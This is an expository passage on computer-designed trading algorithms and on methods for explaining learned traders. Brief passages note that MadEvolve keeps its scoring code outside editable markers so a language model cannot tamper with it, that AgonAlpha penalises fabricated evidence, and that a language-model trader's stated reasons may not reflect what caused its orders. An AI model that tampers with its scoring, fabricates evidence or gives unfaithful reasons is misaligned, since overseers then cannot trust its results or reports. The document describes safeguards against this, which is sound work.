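Genetic programming applies the genetic algorithm to programs instead of lists of numbers. A candidate might be "buy if the average of the last 10 prices is above the average of the last 50". The computer stores this as a tree, with the comparison at the top and the two averages as branches. Crossover swaps branches between two trees, and mutation replaces a branch with a new one. The resulting rule can have a form that nobody wrote, although somebody supplied the building blocks.

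Other searches use a fixed but very flexible form. Dewhurst, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving ab initio trading strategies in heterogeneous environments*, evolved neural networks with 383 adjustable numbers each. Each network receives the latest changes in the price, in the total bids and offers, and in its own cash, shares and profit. It then returns whether to buy or sell, how much, and at what price.

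The networks evolved in a simulated market alongside six kinds of hand-written trader. Some quote at random, some follow trends, and others make markets or trade towards a price they treat as fair. In each generation, the program ran 24 separate markets and then pooled the networks. It drew 17 networks at random and ranked them by total profit. It kept one, choosing the best with probability one half, the second best with probability one quarter, and so on. It then replaced the other 16 with mutated copies of the survivor. The team ran 100 generations and repeated the process 100 times, for a total of 240,000 simulated markets. The initial random networks made no profit, but within about ten generations the evolved networks were the dominant traders.

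Dewhurst and colleagues then ran a backtest, a trial on past market data, in which the best networks from generation 10 traded euros and pounds against the dollar. They couldn't afford real order-book data, so they gave the networks the changes in bids and offers that their simulator associated with each real price movement. They picked the five most profitable networks on data from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on data from 2016 to 2019. The five made money on average, by a clear margin.

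The team emphasised that the networks' weights evolved without any real financial data, but the five networks were chosen using several years of it. That choice mattered a great deal, because the evolved networks as a group made profits quite similar to those of random networks, and their average profit could have been zero. Evolution in the simulator may therefore have contributed less to the five networks' results than selection on real prices did.

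The backtest also left out transaction costs, even though the networks could trade every ten seconds. Hand-written safety rules halted any network that lost too much or tried to hold more than 150 contracts. Dewhurst and colleagues acknowledged that they had not traded with real money, and called the difference "profound".

A search can also look for one component of a trader. An "alpha" is a formula that scores many shares at once, in the hope that high-scoring shares will do better than the rest. *AgonAlpha* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such formulas with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One model writes a hypothesis and 16 candidate formulas. A platform run by the investment firm WorldQuant tests them on past data, and a tournament repeatedly drops the lower-scoring half. A second model then looks for reasons to reject the winner. It can rerun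 the tests, and if it finds fabricated evidence, the formula's score drops to zero. A scheduler decides which line of ideas to pursue next.

Five of the researchers ran the system and submitted 60 formulas, and the platform graded 17 of them "spectacular". No human wrote any of the formulas. The standing instructions for the two models were 101 lines long. Such searches can take a lot of computing time; Ye and colleagues estimate that a rival system, CogAlpha, needs roughly 500 hours on H100 chips per run. The formulas only produce signals, and something else has to turn those into orders.

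### Language models that rewrite trading code

In *MadEvolve*, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite the trading program itself, starting from a simple hand-written one that trades bitcoin. The original program forecasts the next price movements from three averages of recent returns, turns the forecast into a target holding, and places one limit order a minute to move towards that target. Markers in the source code show which part the models may change. The simulator, the data loading and the profit calculation lie outside the markers, so a model can't raise its score by tampering with them.

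The search repeats five steps:

1. The system picks a parent program from its database, usually a good one but sometimes an unusual one.
2. It fetches a few other programs as inspiration, including the best so far.
3. It sends a language model the parent's code, its results and the other programs. The model returns an edit about 70% of the time and a complete rewrite of the permitted block otherwise.
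4. The new program trades through 2024 in a backtest. Its score is its profit after fees and market impact.
5. The program goes into the database with its score and may become a parent.

This is still an evolutionary search, but a language model generates the mutations. A random change to a line of code nearly always breaks it, while a language model can produce a change that a programmer might have tried.

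Three of the searches tested about a thousand programs each, and the two with reported times took 15 and 19 hours. The search over forecast and strategy together tested 743 programs in about 16 hours. Kvasiuk and colleagues then tried the winners, unchanged, on data from January to October 2025:

| What the models could rewrite | Profit in 2024 | Profit in 2025 | Sharpe ratio in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
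| Nothing (the original program) | $83,000 | $47,000 | 3.82 |
| Target holding | $533,000 | $271,000 | 4.45 |
| Order placement | $2,238,000 | $1,205,000 | 5.12 |
| Target holding and order placement | $973,000 | $473,000 | 5.11 |
| Forecast inputs and the whole strategy | $1,855,000 | $724,000 | 5.65 |

The Sharpe ratio divides average return by its variability, so trading the same way with more money leaves it unchanged. That makes it a better column for comparison than profit, because the winning programs traded far more than the original. The order-placement winner's volume in 2024 was 20 times as high. Kvasiuk and colleagues calculated what the original would have earned if scaled up to match each winner. In 2025 the winners earned between 1.2 and 2.9 times that amount, far below the 26-fold gain in the profit column.

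The search with the most freedom had the best Sharpe ratio, but it also lost the most between the two periods. Its profit in 2025 was 39% of its profit in 2024, compared with 57% for the original program. (The 2025 period was shorter, so some drop was to be expected.)

All these profits depend on the simulator. It assumes that an order fills completely once the price passes its limit, and it uses prices combined from several exchanges, so nobody could have traded at exactly those prices. Kvasiuk and colleagues call the set-up far from realistic and leave live trading to future work. They don't report what the language models cost, since Google and Anthropic donated the credits.

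A related system, *AlgoEvolve* (Sharma and Shroff, 2026), also automates some of the instructions to the language model. One model writes trading programs, and another revises the first one's prompt after reading a report on the search's progress. The prompt has four parts, including how bold the changes should be and what to focus on, and the second model rewrites one part at a time. With costs of 0.1% per trade, the best version reached an annualised Sharpe ratio of 5.60, against an average of 1.21 for the whole population of prompts. The simpler system without prompt evolution had a Sharpe ratio of 5.71, though it earned only a third as much per day. The tests, of 20 and 30 days, were too short to rank the two systems reliably.

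Both systems use language models only at design time, and the finished trader is ordinary code. In many other language-model traders, the model's output determines what to buy and sell. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems whose trading decisions researchers had tested in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Only 47 of the 80 studies reported explicit transaction costs, so Kvasiuk's and Sharma's teams were more careful than many in this respect.

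### What people still choose

The first claim of the 2011 warning is that people will have "little or no" part in designing these traders. In the systems above, people made at least these choices:

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Objective | The form and size of a market maker's inventory penalty; profit after market impact for Kvasiuk and colleagues |
| Data | Bitcoin prices by the minute, with 2024 for the search and 2025 for the test |
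| Simulator | The six hand-written kinds of trader that Dewhurst and colleagues put in their market |
| Search space | 383 network weights; the block of code between two markers |
| Risk limits | The 150-contract limit; the shutdown loss in the system of Dempster and Leemans |
| Deployment | Whether to trade with real money at all |

These choices can matter more than the details the computer fills in. For example, doing nothing scores well in several of these searches. The market-making agent without a penalty drifted towards doing nothing. In Sharma and Shroff's early trials, programs that never traded satisfied the risk constraints perfectly, and later a search with a fixed prompt spent eight generations producing programs that made no trades. Kvasiuk and colleagues avoided the Sharpe ratio as their objective because a program can raise it by trading only when it is most confident. Each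 team noticed or anticipated the problem and wrote the objective or the training penalty to account for it.

Early versions of *MadEvolve* produced programs that did very well on the 2024 data but poorly on later data. The team therefore also restricted the search space by capping the number of adjustable parameters, typically at 15 to 20.

Even the wording of a prompt may affect the results. Kvasiuk and colleagues also tried a simpler search with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In one run of 200 attempts, the best program made 627% more profit on the 2025 data than the original. In another run, with a slightly different prompt, the gain was 44%. Some of that gap could be luck, since they report only the two runs and found the process noisy.

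So "no involvement" is false for every system described here. "Little" is harder to judge, because it depends on what one counts.

### What firms use

Laboratory systems don't show what is running in real markets, and there is little public evidence of it. A natural place to look was the Systemic Risk Centre's reunion of Foresight contributors, held at the London School of Economics in spring 2023. Houstoun reminded the audience of the forecast about computer-designed traders, but his favourable verdict covered computers, clouds and artificial intelligence together. According to the centre's account, he thought the project had missed digital currencies and the growth of software and other things sold as a service. The account includes no count or example of computer-designed traders. The other speakers mostly discussed speed, off-exchange trading, small investors and technical standards.

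The most detailed recent account is *AI in Trading* (2026) from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that drew on discussions with its members. It separates several uses that are often grouped together as "AI trading", but gives no percentages.

The most common of the newer methods uses a machine-learning model to forecast a price, a volume or how easy it will be to trade. The model passes the forecast to a conventional program that places the orders. The law firm Sidley (2024) reported that most investment managers were using AI to support human decisions, while some were exploring autonomous systems based on reinforcement learning.

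Learned policies are closer to use in the market. One of FMSB's case studies describes a currency dealer that uses reinforcement learning to improve the execution of its orders and adjust the prices it offers clients. Another describes two firms that run reinforcement-learning market makers in corporate bonds. Both are illustrative scenarios, so they show what practitioners consider plausible but not how many firms do it. There is at least one concrete case, an order type on the Nasdaq exchange that uses reinforcement learning and that, according to the trade website LiquidityFinder, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved. An order type governs how the exchange handles an order that a customer has already decided to send, so this is also a use of reinforcement learning in execution.

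These sources give no figure for strategies designed without people. FMSB describes autonomous investment strategies as a longer-term possibility and reports that no trading system now in use is fully autonomous. Human traders supervise the systems, and limits on price, order size and position are separate from the AI. FMSB's members have an interest in reassuring regulators, but the Dutch regulator seems to take a similar view of the timing. It wants accountability standards in place before firms deploy autonomous trading agents at scale, according to a summary by RegAlert.

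FMSB, however, is describing how systems operate, whereas the 2011 claim was about how people design them. FMSB's description would still be accurate if a program from a search like *MadEvolve* ran under close human supervision and within all the usual limits.

The law can cause the same confusion. The EU defines algorithmic trading partly by "limited or no human intervention", which sounds similar to Cliff's phrase. But *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes on guidance from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, explains that the test is whether a computer determines details of the order. A hand-written salami slicer would meet that test. Figures for algorithmic trading therefore don't show who, or what, designed the algorithms.

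The newest survey, by the trade magazine The TRADE (2026), covered long-only fund managers, who buy shares but don't bet on falling prices. It found renewed growth in algorithmic trading and a decisive shift towards execution tools that adjust to market conditions in real time. That supports the forecast that traders would become more adaptive, but this survey also doesn't show whether a person or an optimiser designed the tools. ESMA's briefing of February 2026 doesn't show this either. It covers artificial intelligence because of its "extended use" in algorithmic trading, according to Markets Media's *ESMA Issues Supervisory Briefing On Algo Trading* (2026).

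### Has the human part moved or shrunk?

On one reading, people have moved from writing the trading rules to writing the objectives, the simulators and the limits. This fits the experiments well, since the half-penny inventory charge, the cap on parameters and the choice of profit over the Sharpe ratio all took judgement, and a poor choice could ruin the result. Cliff, Brown and Treleaven forecast this shift.

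On the other reading, people now do less of the work. Cliff wrote trading rules for ZIP, but Dewhurst and colleagues wrote none for their networks. Ye and colleagues wrote no formulas, and Sharma and Shroff also automated part of the prompt. People used to check the results too, but in *AgonAlpha* a second language model does much of the checking.

The two readings are compatible, because much of the remaining work only has to be done once. Building a trustworthy simulator and a sensible objective may take a team months, but the next search then needs little more than computer time. Van Oort and colleagues cite an estimate that a short-term strategy takes three to seven months to develop and then works for only three or four. A search that finishes overnight would make development much shorter than the strategy's useful life, provided that its results hold up in live trading, which none of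 these experiments has shown.

If they do hold up, the human work per trading program could become very small even while the total stays large. A single carefully written objective might produce hundreds of programs, and nobody would need to read most of them before they traded. "Little" human involvement would then fairly describe each program but not the system that produced it.

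## What it means to explain a trader's behaviour

Somebody may have to explain what a firm's trading program did even if nobody has read the program. According to the 2011 warning, this will be very hard when a machine designed the program. How hard it is depends on what the person asking wants to know, because people use "explanation" to mean at least five different things.

### Five answers to one question

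The ZIP seller from the earlier example was asking 120 when another seller accepted a bid of 110, so it cut its price to 117. Suppose a buyer who would pay at most 118 then accepts. Why did the seller sell at 117?

| Kind of explanation | Answer |
|---|---|
| The code | A copy of the program and its settings |
| The mechanism | When another seller accepts a lower bid, a seller with goods left moves its own price part of the way towards that bid |
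| Why the design works | A seller that stays above the going price loses buyers to its rivals, so following recent deals keeps it in business |
| What would have happened otherwise | After a deal at 115 the seller would have asked 118.50, and this buyer would have refused |
| What caused this sale | The deal at 110, which brought the price within the buyer's reach |

We can have some of these explanations without the others. Someone with the code but no record of the day's quotes can work out the mechanism but not why the price was 117 at that moment. With the record, they can trace the sale to the deal at 110 and still not know why such traders do well. The code alone is not enough to explain why the design works, because that also depends on how the buyers and the rival sellers behave.

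Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes between knowing which algorithm a scientific program follows, how the code carries it out, and what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and data. A trading program can follow a well-understood algorithm in correct code and still send an absurd order because it received a faulty price during one run.

### Secrecy, skill and complexity

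In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people may lack an explanation. The firm may keep its code secret, though a regulator with the right powers can make it disclose the code. The reader may not know how to read code, but can hire someone who does. Or the program may be so complex that even an expert with full access can't follow how it gets its results.

Automated design mostly affects complexity. Firms guard their hand-written algorithms just as closely, and a fund manager who can't read code is no better off if a person wrote it. But automated design does make disclosure less useful. A regulator who forces a firm to open its files normally expects somebody at the firm to understand them, and nobody may if an automated search produced the algorithm.

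Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, distinguishes three degrees of complexity. A system is fathomable if a person can take in the whole of it at once, as with a simple formula. A long list of rules is intelligible, because an expert can inspect it piece by piece but can't take it in all at once. A deep neural network is only tractable, meaning that a computer can carry out every step of the calculation, but the steps don't form an account that a person can follow. Zerilli puts human beings in the same class as deep networks.

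### The argument from missing reasons

Cliff didn't spell out why automated design should make a trader harder to explain. One way to fill in the argument has four premises:

1. People explain artefacts by their designers' reasons.
2. A design that came from a search has no reasons behind it except its score on the objective.
3. Many different designs reach similar scores, so the score doesn't explain why the trader has this design and not another.
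4. The trader goes on changing after deployment, so any explanation soon goes out of date.

People often explain artefacts by their designers' reasons, but they don't have to. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "design stance" means predicting what a thing will do by assuming that its parts have functions and perform them properly. In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) argue that this covers two practices. We may assume that a designer gave the parts their functions, or we may assign the functions ourselves. For example, engineers investigating an exploded gas tank may conclude that a light switch functioned as the detonator, though nobody designed it for that. Similarly, an analyst can say that part of a trader found by automated search functions as a brake on its holdings, even though no designer put a brake there.

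Inferring something's function from what it is good for can lead to mistakes. Vermaas and colleagues discuss some Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper, which would work as batteries, so one might conclude that they were batteries. On a rival account, they held sacred scrolls, and their makers believed that the metals protected the scrolls against divine terror. Anyone who assigns functions to the parts of a trading algorithm found by automated search has only evidence of what those parts would be good for. A parameter may look perfectly suited to some job but do nothing, so the analyst has to change it and see whether the algorithm's behaviour changes.

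Designers' reasons are also missing from much human work. Creel describes how climate models accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in theory. Cliff arrived at ZIP's margin rules partly by trial and error. We explain human traders' decisions by what they wanted and believed, most of which we cannot check, and not by the workings of their neurons. A trading algorithm found by automated search may be hard to explain but still easier to explain than the person it replaced.

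The reasons behind a design found by automated search include the reasons for the search itself, as well as the design's score. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a network that learns to recognise objects can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can learn to understand. The trained network has millions of weights that nobody understands. They conclude that the objective, the learning rule and the network's general structure offer a better route to understanding than the weights do. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) calls facts of this sort "design explanations".

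The half-penny inventory charge largely explains why a market maker avoids holding shares, and somebody chose it to have that effect. *Learning by Design* (2021) has eight questions for developers about how they want a learned model to behave and why. If they write down their answers before training, others can check the finished model against them, much as they can check a scientific experiment against a plan registered in advance.

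The designers' goals explain only part of a trader's behaviour. The search may have produced something other than what the designers hoped for, as when a market maker learned to quote prices at which nobody would trade with it. The goals also can't explain a single order, because a penalty that applies at every step doesn't explain why the agent sold at 10:04 and not at 10:05.

Different designs can reach similar scores. *Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) gives an example in which several networks with different weights compute exactly the same function, and asks which network's explanation to rely on. If two traders compute the same function, they will send the same orders whatever happens, so the choice between their explanations matters only for understanding the mechanism. But traders with similar scores may compute different functions. One may earn £1,000 a day by buying after falls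 and another by quoting on both sides of the market, so we can infer very little from the score about what either will do.

Someone who has to explain a trader's orders can examine that trader and ignore the other designs the search might have found. Those alternatives matter when explaining why the firm ended up with this design, which is partly due to luck in the random starting point. They also matter to anyone who wants to learn about markets from a winning design. Cliff's unfamiliar auctions, for example, probably won because of the simple traders he had used.

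Adaptive traders are harder to explain because they keep changing after deployment, whether a person or an automated search designed them. As with ZIP, a firm that keeps full records can replay the day. For a currency trader like Dempster and Leemans's, those records must include the changing weights. Automated design makes the problem worse only if the firm repeats the search. If the firm produces a new design every morning, an explanation of Monday's trader may be useless for Tuesday's.

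### Thompson's circuit

A better argument for Cliff's claim comes from electronics. As a precedent for machine-designed traders, *Technology trends in the financial markets* cites circuits that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. Thompson describes an early one in detail in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*.

Thompson used a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings, and gave a genetic algorithm one corner of it, with 100 cells. A list of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any other timing component. A cell reacts within about five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, and many people thought the task was impossible.

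The search began with 50 random designs. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The experiment took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on a different project.

Thompson then had the equivalent of the code, all 1,800 bits, but could not tell from it how the circuit worked. To find out which cells mattered, he fixed their outputs at constant values, a few at a time, and watched for errors. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Thompson suggested that they might act on their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked across the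 ten-degree temperature range that had occurred during the search, but made mistakes outside it. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

Thompson argues that engineers' circuits are easier to follow because engineers couldn't build them otherwise. Nobody can work out all the physics of a chip at once, so engineers divide a circuit into parts they can understand one at a time and restrict how the parts affect each other. A person who designs something by hand therefore has to understand it fairly well to get it working, and can explain it to others afterwards. A search only needs to measure the result, so it can produce a working design without that understanding. Cliff relied on this when he let ZIP grow to sixty parameters.

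Thompson's search for a circuit could exploit the physics of one particular chip. A trader is ordinary software, so the same code with the same inputs and random draws should give the same orders on any computer. However, a search for traders can exploit simplifications in its simulator, such as orders that always fill completely.

Later laboratory tests showed how most of the circuit worked, but did not identify the physical effect it used to measure time. They also showed that the circuit returned to a fixed state during every cycle of the tone, so it was very unlikely to begin malfunctioning after months of normal service. An engineer who only wanted to know whether it would keep working would not have needed a fuller explanation.

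A search can also keep the engineers' restrictions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should use models that are readable from the start, rather than build black boxes and explain them afterwards. For traders, that would mean limiting the search space to short formulas or small programs. How much profit this would lose is unclear. Thompson thought his unrestricted search used the chip more efficiently than a human designer would, and Lillicrap and Kording note that simplified systems tend to perform poorly in complex domains. But Cliff's ZIP60 searches did best when they started simple, and Kvasiuk and colleagues chose to cap the number of parameters. Where overfitting is the main danger, limiting the search to readable traders may lose little or no profit.

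### Two traders with the same code

Suppose two traders have the same code, but a programmer called Ann wrote one and an automated search found the other. Both contain a rule to cancel all orders if nobody has traded for 40 seconds. Because their code is the same, they share a mechanism, they would respond in the same way to any change in the market, and any given trade would have the same cause in both. What do we know about Ann's trader that we don't know about the other?

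Suppose two trading algorithms both withdraw their orders after 40 seconds without a trade. Ann wrote this rule into the first because, in her experience, a gap that long usually means that the price feed has failed. If the firm later installs a direct check on the feed, it can delete the rule. If the algorithm withdraws its orders on a quiet afternoon before Christmas, that is a side effect Ann didn't want. The second algorithm was designed by automated optimisation, and it has the rule because designs that contained it scored well. The feed may sometimes have failed in the test data, or the rule may have avoided some quirk of the simulator, or it may have made no difference. We can't say whether this algorithm's withdrawal before Christmas is a fault, since the only standard is the score.

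Ann's reason also bears on how the trader will do in untested conditions, because it applies wherever a price feed can fail. Vermaas and colleagues quote the philosopher Ruth Millikan's argument that if some creature had come to behave rationally by pure accident, we would be foolish to expect it to continue. A search isn't an accident, but it selects for the score in its test markets, so its choice is evidence about similar markets and not much else.

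All this assumes that Ann is right. Perhaps the feed never fails, and the rule makes money because long silences tend to come before large price moves. Her reason would then explain why she wrote the rule but not why it works, which she would understand no better than we understand the searched trader. She may also have tried 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds on last year's prices, kept the best and come up with the price feed explanation afterwards. In that case she did a small search by hand and left no record of it. An automated search can at least keep every candidate and its score, so we could look up how similar designs did without the rule.

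So the identical traders differ in what we know about their purpose, and perhaps in why we think they work. But we don't need Ann's help to explain why one of them cancelled an order at 10:04.

### Four hard cases

Every equation in ZIP60 is known, so anyone with the day's records can trace a trade to its cause. Its sixty parameters are too many to hold in mind, but an analyst can look up the row for the case at hand. But the values themselves remain unexplained, even after Cliff's statistical analysis. More parameters would make them harder to explain. *Technology trends in the financial markets* remarks that hundreds of control knobs may be impossibly daunting for a person, while the difference between ten and thousands hardly matters to an optimiser.

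**A ten-symbol formula.** Imagine that a search returns this rule for scoring shares, and that the trader buys the ones with the highest scores:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{c-l}{h-l}\times v$$

Here $c$ is the day's closing price, $l$ and $h$ are the day's lowest and highest prices, and $v$ is the volume as a multiple of its usual level. A share that ranged from £10.00 to £10.40 and closed at £10.30 on twice its usual volume scores −1.5. If it had closed at £10.10, it would have scored −0.5 and been a better candidate to buy.

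Creel warns that programs from genetic programming are often too long and unintuitive for people to understand, but this one fits on a line. Its mechanism and the cause of any purchase are completely clear, yet nobody knows why it should make money. We could make up a story to fit the formula with or without its minus sign, so such a story is no evidence for the formula. With the minus sign, we can say that a close near the day's high on heavy volume means buyers got carried away, so the price will fall back. If the search had returned the formula without it, we could have said that heavy volume confirms a genuine rise. A reason that somebody wrote down before the search would be stronger evidence.

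When the trader is a neural-network policy, the firm has all the weights and can run the network again with any input changed. The firm can find out, for example, what the trader would have done if it had held 200 fewer shares. It can run thousands of such tests, but it doesn't have a short description that covers the results.

There may be no short explanation of a trading algorithm's behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses, where three rules are enough for unbeatable play even though 255,168 games are possible, with Go, for which no short set of rules for expert play is known. They also report that image-recognition networks trained on a standard set of photographs could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed versions were unreadable. Nobody has shown whether trading is more like noughts and crosses or Go, and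 the answer probably depends on the task. Selling a large holding in three hours, for example, may need only a few rules.

Their view dates from 2019, but the difficulty remains. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes what networks learn as mostly incomprehensible and hard to separate into parts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) is a little more hopeful, because researchers can measure and manipulate everything inside such a model, though they don't yet agree on a framework for interpreting it. Some networks seem only to memorise their training data for a long time, then abruptly start to handle new data well, usually becoming simpler inside as they do. If trading policies behave this way, the ones that carry over to new markets might also be easier to explain.

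**A language-model trader that gives reasons.** This model produces an explanation with each order, such as a sentence giving a bad earnings report as the reason for a sale. People give each other this kind of explanation, and it is by far the easiest of the four to read. But the model produces the explanation the same way it produces the order, through a calculation as opaque as any other large network's, and the explanation may not describe what led to the sale.

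Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is often enough to judge whether an automated decision was justified, provided that it tracks what the system actually does. To test this, someone can delete the earnings report from the model's input and run the model again, preferably many times, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently. If the model sells just as often, it didn't need the report to make that decision. A client who only wants to know whether the sale broke the fund's limits can check the order without the explanation or the test.

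## Methods for explaining a learned trader

A firm can explain a learned trader in several ways without reading its weights. Each should be judged by whether somebody could use the explanation to predict an order or find a fault. Many studies test only whether the explanation makes sense to a person who knows markets. The made-up stories about heavy volume would pass that test whether the formula's sign was positive or negative.

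### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. The usual method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a trading algorithm, the method treats each input as a player and the algorithm's output as the winnings.

Suppose a network returns the position that the trader should take. An unusual order imbalance (far more shares bid for than offered) would by itself move this output by 0.3 from its normal level. An unusual spread would by itself move it by 0.1. Together they move it by 0.6. To divide the 0.6, add the inputs one at a time, in each possible order:

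| Order | Imbalance adds | Spread adds |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance first | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Spread first | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The imbalance gets 0.4 and the spread gets 0.2. In general, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $C$ is a group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(C)$ is the change in output when only the inputs in $C$ are known. The fraction is the chance that exactly the inputs in $C$ come before $i$ in a random order. The shares always add up to the whole change. Thirty inputs form more than a billion groups, so in practice people estimate the shares with programs such as SHAP.

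The shares can mislead anyone who uses them to predict the output. If the spread goes back to normal, the output falls to 0.3, but a reader who has seen only the shares will expect it to fall by 0.2, to 0.4. The two inputs together produce an extra 0.2 that neither produces alone, and the method splits this evenly between them.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. A trained policy can't run on only some of its inputs, so the analyst has to choose values for the missing ones. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses values that are likely given the inputs that remain. If the imbalance and the last price move always rise and fall together, and the network's output depends only on the imbalance, then either input is enough to fill in the other. Each therefore gets half the credit, although the price move has no effect. Filling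 the gaps at random from past data instead correctly gives the price move no credit, but it means running the network on order books that never occur, where its output may be arbitrary.

Trading decisions also form a sequence, and a Shapley value for one order covers only one step of it. Suppose a market maker sells 100 shares, and the Shapley values attribute the sale mostly to its holding of 500. It holds 500 because of its own earlier purchases, which need explaining too. It may also have learned in training to sell early to avoid an expensive forced sale later, but that later sale isn't among the inputs because it hasn't happened. Shapley values can instead be used to divide up the total reward from a whole trading session. But *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021), which deals with teams of cooperating agents, points out that this requires many simulated sessions and gives only average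 contributions, which can't explain a particular action.

Even so, attribution can produce a claim worth testing. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents* (2023) applied SHAP to an agent that hedges by trading shares. When transaction costs were high, the agent's current holding became the second most important input. The study interprets this as inertia, meaning that the agent has learned a band around its current holding within which it doesn't trade. If so, a small change in the ideal holding should produce no order, which anyone with a record of the agent's trades can check. The study provides this kind of evidence in a histogram that compares the agent's trades on day 15 with those of a standard hedging rule.

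Research on portfolio agents has accepted weaker evidence for its explanations. *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied three methods, including SHAP, to an agent that trained on data from 2015 to 2017 and traded in 2017 and 2018. The importance of each input varied with market conditions, and the paper concluded that the methods gave clear insights into the agent's choices. But the methods would have produced importance scores for any agent, so the scores alone don't show that the explanation is right. The paper left tests with real investors to future work.

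For each stock, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) calculates a share for every factor (a characteristic that investors use to choose stocks) on every day of the period that the agent looks back over. Adding up the shares shows which factors contributed to the agent's position in Oracle during 2020. The paper lists users' trust and insights into how a model may be improved as benefits. It is too early to count trust as a benefit, because nobody has checked that the shares predict what the agent does.

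In an earlier study, *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, Guan and Liu (2021) used integrated gradients, which add up the effect on the output as the inputs move gradually from a baseline to their actual values. They concluded that their agents did better than other methods because the agents were better at predicting several steps ahead. This explains why the design works, but it would not help anyone explain a single trade.

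### Copying the trader

Another approach is to train a simple program to imitate the trader, then read the copy. The copy is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions (such as whether the holding exceeds 200 shares) that ends in an order.

A decision tree fitted only to records of what the trader does in many situations goes wrong once it starts to trade, because its mistakes lead to situations that the records don't cover. For example, if it buys where the trader would have waited, it ends up holding shares in situations that the trader never reached. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), which isn't about trading, therefore also collects situations that the tree reaches and adds the original model's choices there to the training data.

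To measure how good a copy is, run both programs on situations that the copy has not trained on and count how often they choose the same action:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat\pi(x)=\pi(x)\bigr].$$

Here $D$ is the set of new situations, $\pi$ is the original trader, $\hat\pi$ is the copy, and the bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. A high score can mean very little. If a trader does nothing in 97 situations out of 100, a copy that never trades has a fidelity of 97%. The agreement rate in the three situations where the original trades is far more informative.

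A faithful tree may also be too large to read as a whole. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), another study from outside finance, trees at most 15 questions deep had about 1,800 questions each. Explaining any single action still takes no more than 15 answers.

Fidelity also gives every decision equal weight, while a few decisions may bring in most of a trader's profit. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, designed a copying method with this in mind. It uses the original's own estimates of how much better or worse each action is than its usual choice in that situation, a quantity called the advantage. The copy, with adjustable weights $\theta$, maximises

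$$J(\theta)-\eta\,L(\theta),$$

where $J$ is the copy's average advantage, $L$ measures how far its action probabilities are from the original's, and $\eta$ sets the balance between them. When buying and selling are worth about the same, choosing the wrong one hardly affects $J$. When the price is about to jump, it affects $J$ a great deal.

They tried the method on a trader that used order-book data to buy one unit of an asset, sell one unit short or do nothing. The original consisted of large collections of decision trees, and the standard importance scores rated most of its inputs as important. The copy was a linear formula that reduced to two inputs, the number of shares at the best bid and the number at the best offer. It buys if more shares are waiting at the bid and sells if more are waiting at the offer. With 500 shares at the best bid and 400 at the best offer, as in the order book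 at 10:04, it would buy.

This explanation can be used to predict what the trader will do with any new order book. It also reveals a weakness, since a trader that reverses its position whenever the two queues change places will run up large transaction costs. This didn't surprise Dispoto and colleagues, who had left these costs out of the reward and noted that the rule was profitable without them. But a risk manager who received only the trained trader could have spotted the problem from the rule.

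They don't report the copy's fidelity, so we don't know how many of the original's orders the rule would have predicted. They compared profits over six runs and found the copy's satisfactory next to the original's, but two traders can earn the same profit from different orders. The signal was also familiar, since *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* had studied it ten years earlier. People readily believe a rule they already know, which makes it more important to report fidelity.

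### Changing one condition at a time

Experimenting on the trader itself, rather than on a copy, avoids the question of whether the copy is faithful. For example, a researcher can save a simulated market at 10:04 and restart it from that point with a spread of six pence instead of four. If everything else is the same, including the random draws, any difference in the trader's next order is due to the spread.

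The comparison is clearest for that next order, because afterwards the other simulated traders also respond to the wider spread, and within a minute the two markets may differ in every respect. Changing one condition at a time also misses the effects of combinations. In the Shapley example, testing the imbalance and the spread separately would suggest that together they move the output by 0.4, but they actually move it by 0.6.

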